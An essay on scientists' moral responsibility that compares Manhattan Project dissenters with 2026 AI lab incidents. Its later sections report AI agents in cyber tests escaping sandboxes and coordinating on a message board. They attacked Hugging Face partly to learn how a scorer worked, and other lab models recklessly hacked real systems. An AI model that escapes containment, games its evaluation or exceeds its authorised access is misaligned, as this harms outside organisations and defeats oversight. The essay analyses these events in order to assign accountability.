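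The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could easily refute the rest. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anybody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

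Rotblat stopped contributing to the bomb when he left the project, so he was not complicit in the work that followed. He did little to prevent the bomb's use, because his colleagues never heard his reasons and the project went on without him. His preventive work came later, when he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from many countries discussed the nuclear danger. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences. In *Retrospective*, an obituary, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

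Rotblat wondered why others who had feared a German bomb stayed on the project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists wanted to delay any debate about using the bomb until after the first test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. He was relying on conversations, some of them much later, so his proportions are only an impression. He did not claim to be better than the others, and said he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

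### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, after Germany's defeat, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The news reached the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Franck, a physicist, formed a committee of seven. They finished their report on June 11.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) based its case mainly on the arms race that would follow the war. The basic physics was common knowledge, so secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. Within ten years, other countries might have bombs that could each destroy more than five square miles of a city. The United States was unusually vulnerable because its industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities. The report argued that international control was therefore the best protection,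 and that this required trust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished.

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It said the United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If international control looked unlikely, the report suggested that it might be better to put off even the demonstration, because that would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead. The report's forecast of an arms race held up fairly well, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It is much harder to say whether a demonstration would have led to international control.

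Franck and colleagues said they had a duty to speak, though they claimed no authority on national policy, because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They added that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but that the danger was now far too great for that.

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told him falsely that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton added a cover note complaining that Franck's committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. On June 21 the Interim Committee confirmed its advice to use the bomb without warning, according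 to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. The public first saw the report in May 1946, in censored form.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard bore more responsibility for the bomb than most of the project's scientists. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to start work on a bomb. In the spring of 1945, before he served on Franck's committee, he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman.

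The first version of Szilard's petition, dated July 3, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, but Szilard never submitted it and softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17, the day after the first test explosion. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms for Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed, but J. J. Nickson, a medical doctor, was the only other member of Franck's committee to do so.

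Unlike the Franck Report, the petition rested on grounds that Szilard called "purely moral" in his cover letter (1945). He thought arguments from expediency could go either way and were too complicated for a short petition. He also answered the objection that signing would achieve nothing. He wrote that many Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against Nazi acts, even though protest was dangerous and would probably have failed. The scientists could protest at much less risk, so in his view they had less excuse for silence.

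The petition gathered another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, before the military stopped its circulation there as a security risk. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes the petition's route toward Truman. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August. By then Stimson was in Europe with Truman, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

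Szilard underestimated the risk to the signers. On July 4, while Szilard was still collecting names, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for something to use against him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). Groves found nothing, and Szilard suffered relatively little harm. Most of the other signers had less standing to protect them. Few of them continued in weapons work after the war. Some could not get a security clearance, and others did not want to continue. Officials also drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date each left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

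### The case against a special say

Four physicists advised the Interim Committee as its Scientific Panel: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On June 16, 1945, they wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists had no "proprietary rights" over atomic energy. They had thought about it longer than most citizens but claimed no special competence in the political, social and military problems it raised.

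The panel nevertheless recommended direct military use. If a lack of political competence counted against Franck's committee, it counted against the panel too. Oppenheimer could reply that the government had asked for the panel's advice and not for a petition, but this concerns who may speak and doesn't make the advice any better.

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a more personal version of the argument when he declined to support the petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give its makers a voice in its use. He believed that the people as a whole should decide, and that the only proper cause for scientists was to end the secrecy so that people had the facts they needed. But the public did not know the bomb existed, and Teller thought that using it in combat might be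 the best way to inform them, by which time the most important decision would already have been made without them.

Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos, and that he was ashamed of having listened. This recollection should be treated with some caution, because in 1945 he presented his refusal to circulate it as his own view, and Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, notes that in later life he sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing. In his memoirs, Teller agreed with Szilard that the bomb's makers had a special responsibility, and with Oppenheimer that they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and given Truman the plan.

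Teller's afterthought is a good answer to the Scientific Panel. The panel rejected a demonstration because it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". According to Wellerstein, the project had put no technical effort into finding one. Physicists had no special insight into the political question of whether Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration, but only they could design a convincing one. Without a design, Truman had no real alternative to consider. Here expertise does seem to create a special duty to work out the options that nobody else can.

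Franck and Szilard both left the decision to the political leadership and asked it to consider certain facts and arguments first. The panel also failed to address this request when it said that scientists had no proprietary rights. A person can have a duty to warn without any right to decide, as the bystander at the sluice does.

### Bridgman and Heather Douglas

After the war Oppenheimer sounded less sure of himself. In his 1947 lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), he said that "the physicists have known sin". But he also said that a scientist's true responsibility is to the integrity and vigour of his science. He thought that taking responsibility for its results was a modest and mostly ineffective gesture, and at worst a cover for meddling in subjects that scientists did not understand.

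Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard, rejected even the idea that scientists should feel guilty. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God," he told *Time* in 1948. "He put the facts there." He argued that society has no right to hold scientists responsible for the uses of their discoveries, because understanding nature takes a person's full effort and cannot be done under restrictions. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas answered him in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Jalloh reports in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024) that Douglas finds two arguments in Bridgman. The stronger is that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, and the weaker is that moral responsibility for results would burden scientists so heavily that science could not work properly and society would lose too much.

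Almost nobody would defend the strong argument. Against the weaker one, Heather Douglas says that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with other people, and negligence means overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. One of her examples is the first bomb test. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the calculations they did to check for that harm were part of doing the experiment competently.

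She adds that nobody else is in a position to do this thinking for them. Outsiders often cannot foresee where research will lead, and in 1945 they did not know the bomb research existed. Society could appoint supervisors to make the moral judgments, but the supervisors would have to watch the work closely, and scientists would lose much of the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect.

Jalloh thinks Bridgman has a better argument than either of these. On his reading, Bridgman meant that only the values of science should count when scientists, acting as scientists, judge whether a theory is true or an experiment is sound. This is more defensible, but it has little bearing on the choices of 1944 and 1945, which were not about whether a calculation was correct. Rotblat was deciding whether to keep working on a weapon, and Franck and Szilard were addressing their government.

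The weaker argument does apply, because it is about burdens on scientists. Franck's committee did its work in less than two weeks, and signing a petition takes a minute. Neither did physics any noticeable harm. Rotblat gave up more by moving his research into medicine, but he did so by choice and found the work satisfying. The government imposed the heavier burdens, which were the security file, the censorship and the lost clearances. That partly supports a separate warning Bridgman had made since the 1930s, that dependence on government would threaten scientists' freedom. Bridgman himself consulted for the Manhattan Project.

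Heather Douglas's position fits the Franck Report best. An arms race was foreseeable, very few people were in a position to foresee it, and the committee explained the consequences to those who had to decide. Rotblat also did what she asks, since he considered the bomb's purpose when he joined and again when the facts changed. But a duty to consider harm does not determine the conclusion, and a colleague who stayed because he expected the bomb to shorten the war could have considered the harm just as carefully. Her argument counts more clearly against those who put the question off until after the test, which left them very little time to influence anything before the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later.

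A duty based on expertise explains the petition less well. Szilard knew from physics how destructive the bomb would be, but not whether Japan would accept published terms. In his cover letter, he instead argued that because the public knew nothing of the choice, the people inside the project were the only sample of the population able to form an opinion. This argument depends on access to the secret, so it applied to a technician with access as much as to a professor. The signers did include a technician and several research assistants. Many others could not sign because Groves told workers only what they needed for their own jobs, and they did not know that they were making a bomb. A duty based on access weakens once the secret is out, but expertise still matters because the public needs people who can say what the next weapon will do.

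### Saunders's rules for AI workers

William Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on teams preparing for AI systems more capable than people. He sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s and hoped that he would have resigned like Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, turns that comparison into eight rules for people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to do most things a human can do. He prefers rules to case-by-case judgment because both joining the Manhattan Project and bombing Japan had plausible arguments behind them, and because people inside a project are easily biased or misled. In short, the rules are:

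1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority for a dangerous decision that circumstances allow.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. In a race, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate information about how close your rivals are.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try alternatives to racing.
7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
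8. Notice when you cannot uphold your own principles.

Congress knew little about the bomb project, which is why Saunders wants broader authority. Rotblat had a condition for stopping work and stopped when it was met, while the project continued after the German threat had gone. Szilard and Einstein could influence whether the government pursued a bomb, but they had no power over its use once the government did so.

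Saunders says that a one in a thousand chance of ending the world would probably have been too high for the first test. He also says that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify a dangerous decision, but that ten times might. These figures are his own judgments, and he gives no derivation for them. He also wrote that calculations before the test had settled beyond reasonable doubt whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but a reader pointed out that Fermi and others were still rechecking the work up to the day of the test.

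Saunders applied the rules to his own employer. A draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities, did not specify whether the company would release a system at the most severe risk level. He and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release such a system unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI added that commitment. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders eventually lost trust in the leadership and resigned. He advises people who cannot uphold their principles that leaving is the safest default.

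The history only partly supports that advice. Leaving kept Rotblat from contributing further, but neither his departure nor the objections of those who stayed slowed the bomb. Leaving is a way to avoid complicity, but whether it prevents harm depends largely on whether the person can speak afterwards and on who takes over the work. Rotblat had to keep his reasons to himself. Departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares under agreements not to criticise the company, until publicity and pressure made it retreat. AI employees who sign letters or resign today can often explain themselves in public, which makes either choice more useful than it was in 1944.

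The comparison is also weak in other ways. Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb disappeared when Germany gave up on building one, but an AI lab has several rivals at home and abroad, and the race would continue if one dropped out. An exit condition for AI is therefore harder to write and easier to keep postponing. Saunders points out that nuclear physics allowed fairly precise estimates of risk, which AI research probably does not. The bomb was a weapon, and a petition could address the president's decision whether to drop it. There may be no such single decision for AI, because companies sell products with ordinary benefits to millions of people, and harm can come from misuse or from a system behaving in ways its makers did not intend.

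The duty that Franck and Szilard described arose largely because nobody outside the project knew of the danger. Much of the argument about AI is public, so an outsider can read many of the same warnings as an engineer. An engineer still has a special duty when she alone has the facts, for instance about an unreleased model or an unpublished test result.

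## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's staff knew that AI agents in the company's tests had found ways around the limits of the test environment, but the company kept testing. Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do it. California sued OpenAI in November, so a court may have to decide who is responsible for the attack.

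### The test and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in software and use them to break in. It had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be cut off from the internet, but they could still install software through an internal package service. They used this service to communicate with each other and then to reach the internet. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

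METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces much of the trouble to impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some were assigned software flaws that were impossible to exploit. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

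OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues also found transcripts in which agents noted that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. This counts against a suggestion by Fortune (2026) in July that the models may not have considered the work cheating.

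The agents got in by combining flaws in Hugging Face's systems with login credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem related to the tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. California alleges that the repair still occupied the company's security team for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

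### Warnings before the attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI announced its role on July 21. According to California, however, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered that its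 own agents were behind the attack about a week after it ended.

OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks is harder to defend than the late discovery.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | It was still running cyber tests with the same package service a month later |
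| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents that were using the package service to communicate and to probe the network | On-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | It investigated and stopped the ExploitGym tests |

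OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

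Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, though they accepted free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not examine the training incidents in May or the company's response. They can therefore support the account of what the agents did, but not of what the staff knew. OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, so the warnings are probably real. Whether it has disclosed all of them is disputed.

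### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and told the public that it kept such tests under strict control. No court had ruled on these allegations as of November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

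California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that the company had made only 27 of those cases public. The count is OpenAI's own and may include cases that, unlike the one at Hugging Face, involved no attack on anyone else. The suit also describes other intrusions, including access to non-public data from Australian government websites.

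California makes two legal claims. The first is unfair competition, which under state law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state applies it to OpenAI's statements about safety and to its agents' access to other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort. Nonprofits have also used this theory against AI labs. To prove nuisance, the state must show that the danger to internet users outweighs the social value of testing in this way.

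California wants injunctions, the return of money OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation by each of the two named companies in each of the 80 cases, the penalties would total $400,000. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about that much in computing credits. A court could count violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements, but the injunctions and the surrender of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI.

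The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

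Much of the case depends on whether the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the state alleges. Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, even if the details were a surprise. Hardly anyone could have predicted that 700 agents would organise themselves through a package service and attack this particular company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an interview in which Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". But it was easy to foresee that a model being tested for its ability to break into computers might break into the wrong one, and by July 5 agents had already done so inside OpenAI.

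OpenAI's later experiments may also help the state. The company found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that an automatic reviewer from its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI presents these findings partly to reassure people about its products, but they suggest that it already had a tool that could have alerted staff. A lab measuring a model's full ability has a reason to remove safeguards that block an attack, but less reason to go without a reviewer that only alerts staff, since an alert need not lower the model's score.

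### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. There is good evidence that the problem is widespread. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

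However, Pusateri's word "challenge" covers two different problems. Capable agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, which every lab may well have seen. A company also carried on testing after its staff had traced such behaviour to a particular test, and public evidence does not establish that every lab has done that. Poor monitoring may be common, though. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

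Suppose five labs are equally careless and one lab's agents break into Hugging Face. The other four have also imposed unjustified risks, but they did not contribute to this break-in, so the first lab cannot ask them to pay four fifths of the repair costs. The poisoned lake was different because several people's portions of poison combined to cause one harm. Careless labs may jointly create a danger to everyone online, and they could share responsibility for that danger. Even then, no lab would be less culpable because others were careless too.

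An American court considered a similar excuse in 1932, in the case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*. Coal barges sank in a storm that their tugs could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug companies did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held that this did not excuse the tugs' owner, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Courts still treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it.

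A failing that many labs share can reduce blame if it shows that the problem was very hard to avoid. If every lab had used the best known containment methods and agents had still escaped, calling any one lab careless would be unfair. OpenAI could make this argument about the unknown flaw that the agents exploited in July. The argument is much less convincing for the decisions in the table, since OpenAI could have stopped the run on June 27 without solving any technical problem. Pointing to other labs' failures can also count against OpenAI, because the more often labs have seen agents misbehave, the more easily each lab can foresee it.

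Being singled out can still be unfair. If everyone is speeding and the police stop only one driver, she may fairly object to their choice, but she is still answerable to any pedestrian she hit. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, so it is too early to say that California has let OpenAI's rivals off.

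The reply is most persuasive about what to do next. An injunction against one lab would slow its tests but leave the public exposed to its rivals' agents. Safety standards for the whole industry would avoid this problem, and Pusateri said that OpenAI wanted to help develop them. But a company that wants common standards still has a duty to take precautions until they exist.

### Hugging Face's own flaws

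The agents got as far as they did partly because Hugging Face's systems had flaws and its users had not kept their credentials secret. The package software OpenAI used also had flaws that its maker, JFrog, did not know about. Hugging Face, its users and JFrog all helped make the attack possible, but whether any of them deserves blame depends on how careful they were.

OpenAI cannot easily argue that a hidden flaw is a sign of carelessness, because it says the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in JFrog's software. If it was reasonable for OpenAI not to know about that flaw, it may have been just as reasonable for Hugging Face not to know about its own. OpenAI, not Hugging Face, was also testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards turned off.

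If Hugging Face was careless and sought compensation, a California court would reduce its damages by its share of the blame, under the rule of comparative fault. A company with losses of $1 million and 20 per cent of the fault would recover $800,000. It would still have owed its own customers reasonable security. Comparative fault has little bearing on the state's nuisance claim, which concerns a danger to the public rather than Hugging Face's losses.

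OpenAI advises organisations in every industry to prepare for coordinated attacks by AI agents. California argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Both can be right, because a duty to take precautions doesn't settle who should pay for them. A hospital, like the bystander at the pond, should act without waiting for whoever created the danger, but if unsafe testing made its precautions necessary, it has a claim against the lab for their cost.

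### The responsibility gap

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Philosophers who discuss the responsibility gap have actions of this kind in mind.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in his 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap*. He started from the common view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions because the machine follows rules that somebody wrote. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker cannot predict what it will do in a new situation. Matthias concluded that holding the maker responsible for such behaviour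 would be unjust, and nobody could sensibly blame the machine. Society would have to either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Douglas and colleagues' point that developers still control their precautions answers much of this. People at OpenAI decided to run the test, remove safeguards, connect the agents to a shared service and rely on the monitoring they had. They also decided to let the run continue on June 27 and to resume testing on July 7. They made these decisions with some knowledge of the risk. Someone who lets a dog off its lead after it has bitten two people is responsible if it bites a third, even though she could not have known whom it would bite.

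Matthias's argument applies better to the events of early May. On May 8, an agent with no internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It tried to break through the package service to reach them, and failed. If it had succeeded and damaged a stranger's server, OpenAI would have had a better excuse than it had in July. But the excuse would still have been incomplete, because the company had spent about a decade studying how AI systems cheat on their tasks, and each later warning weakened it further.

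In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He argues that responsibility covers several distinct practices. We can treat an action as reflecting someone's character, ask someone to justify it, or hold someone to account with sanctions and demands for repair. If one practice does not fit a machine's behaviour, another may, and people adapt their practices to new kinds of agent. In this case, people can ask OpenAI to pay for the damage and to justify its decision to resume testing, whether or not anyone there intended harm.

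Tigard also thinks people can hold machines themselves to account in some ways, for example by correcting them. OpenAI did something that looks similar when it stopped training the research model and moved it into restricted storage. Porter and colleagues, who deny that an AI system can deserve blame, would see this as prevention. That seems the better description, because restricting the model may protect others but does nothing to repair the harm to Hugging Face.

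There might still be a gap in responsibility inside the company, because each group involved has a partial excuse. The responders who found the message board in June did not run OpenAI's testing programme, and the leaders who could have changed the programme say they did not know what the responders had found. On Thompson's test, the leaders' ignorance excuses them only if it was not negligent, and a company that tests models for hacking ability ought to make sure its leaders hear about agents hacking. California has named two companies and 100 as yet unidentified defendants, but has not singled out whoever gave the advice on June 27. That seems right on the known facts, because blaming one on-call employee would repeat what happened to the safety driver in the Uber case.

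California has partly settled this question in law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault. OpenAI could therefore argue that no reasonable lab would have expected the attack, but not that it isn't liable because the agents acted by themselves. The rule most naturally fits a claim for damages by an injured company, and its effect on a suit by the state may be open to argument.

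Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and how the case differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to do so much damage, but a court upheld his conviction because he had intended to access computers without authorisation. OpenAI apparently intended its agents to stay in their sandboxes, and Delangue said that he saw no malicious intent on its part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The apparent lack of intent makes a hacking charge difficult, but it does not show that OpenAI was careful.

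### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. Both rules assign responsibility after harm occurs, but they also affect what developers do beforehand.

Judge Learned Hand later proposed a test for negligence that compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that pausing a test for a week to repair its sandbox would cost a lab $2 million, and that an escape would cost other people $100 million. If the pause removed a 5 per cent chance of escape, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and the lab would be negligent not to pause. If it removed only a 1 per cent chance, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm, and the lab could reasonably continue the test. If the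 agents then escaped, the victims would bear the $100 million loss under negligence, but the lab would have to pay for it under strict liability.

In this example, a lab that only counts its own costs would make the same decision about the pause under negligence or strict liability. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the two rules differ in how much of a risky activity people undertake. Under negligence, a careful lab pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has no financial reason to run fewer tests. Under strict liability, it pays for that risk every time. Strict liability also means a court doesn't have to decide what containment is reasonable, which is hard when the labs know much more than the judge. The reply that "every lab does it" doesn't affect whether the lab must pay under strict liability, since common practice matters only as evidence of reasonable care.

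The classic English case on strict liability is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. Only the contractors had been careless, but the courts made the owner pay because he had brought something onto his land for his own purposes that was likely to do damage if it escaped. A lab that gathers thousands of agents able to break into computers is in a comparable position. It is uncertain whether the rule extends to AI, though, because American courts usually reserve strict liability for unusually dangerous activities that threaten physical harm, such as blasting, and stolen data and a fortnight of repairs fit that category poorly.

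Strict liability could also discourage useful tests. Suppose a test is worth $500,000 to a lab and leaves $1 million of expected harm to outsiders even with every reasonable precaution, but also gives the public $2 million worth of information about dangerous models, for which the lab cannot charge. The test is worth running, but a strictly liable lab would lose money on it. This is a real objection, especially as contractors and public institutes also run such tests. It is weaker if the lab would also be strictly liable for releasing an untested model, because skipping the test could then leave it with a larger bill.

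Either rule may make labs more secretive. California built its complaint partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a rival that read it might decide to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A duty to report incidents would reduce the problem, because a lab could not then protect itself by staying silent.

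Neither rule would be enough for the worst harms. A company can lose only what it owns, so once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of even larger damages adds little. California's request for an injunction does not depend on how much OpenAI could pay after the harm. A judge who granted it would have to specify which safeguards OpenAI needs before its agents can return to testing.

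## Safety tests that reached real systems

OpenAI designed and ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In several other incidents that came to light between July and September 2026, one organisation supplied the model and another built the test. The tests were meant to help prevent harm by showing labs and governments what a model can do to computer systems before the public gets it. When a test involving two organisations harms an outsider, each can blame the other, and both can say they were trying to make AI safer.

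### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI announced its role on July 21, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In the case Anthropic thought was worst, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.

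Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup that tests models for several labs, had built the tests. Anthropic supplied the models without the filters that block hacking in its products, and told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It says neither company knew of the open connection, and both could have checked the network beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly.

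Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on July 23, the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In saying so, it accepted responsibility for making the fixes but left open who was to blame.

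In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first review had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad. In July, Anthropic had said that the models believed their targets were simulated and that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It withdrew part of that explanation in August, and now thinks the models disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real and that some acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

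### Meta and Google

On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its Muse Spark models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said Irregular had told it about the breach, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

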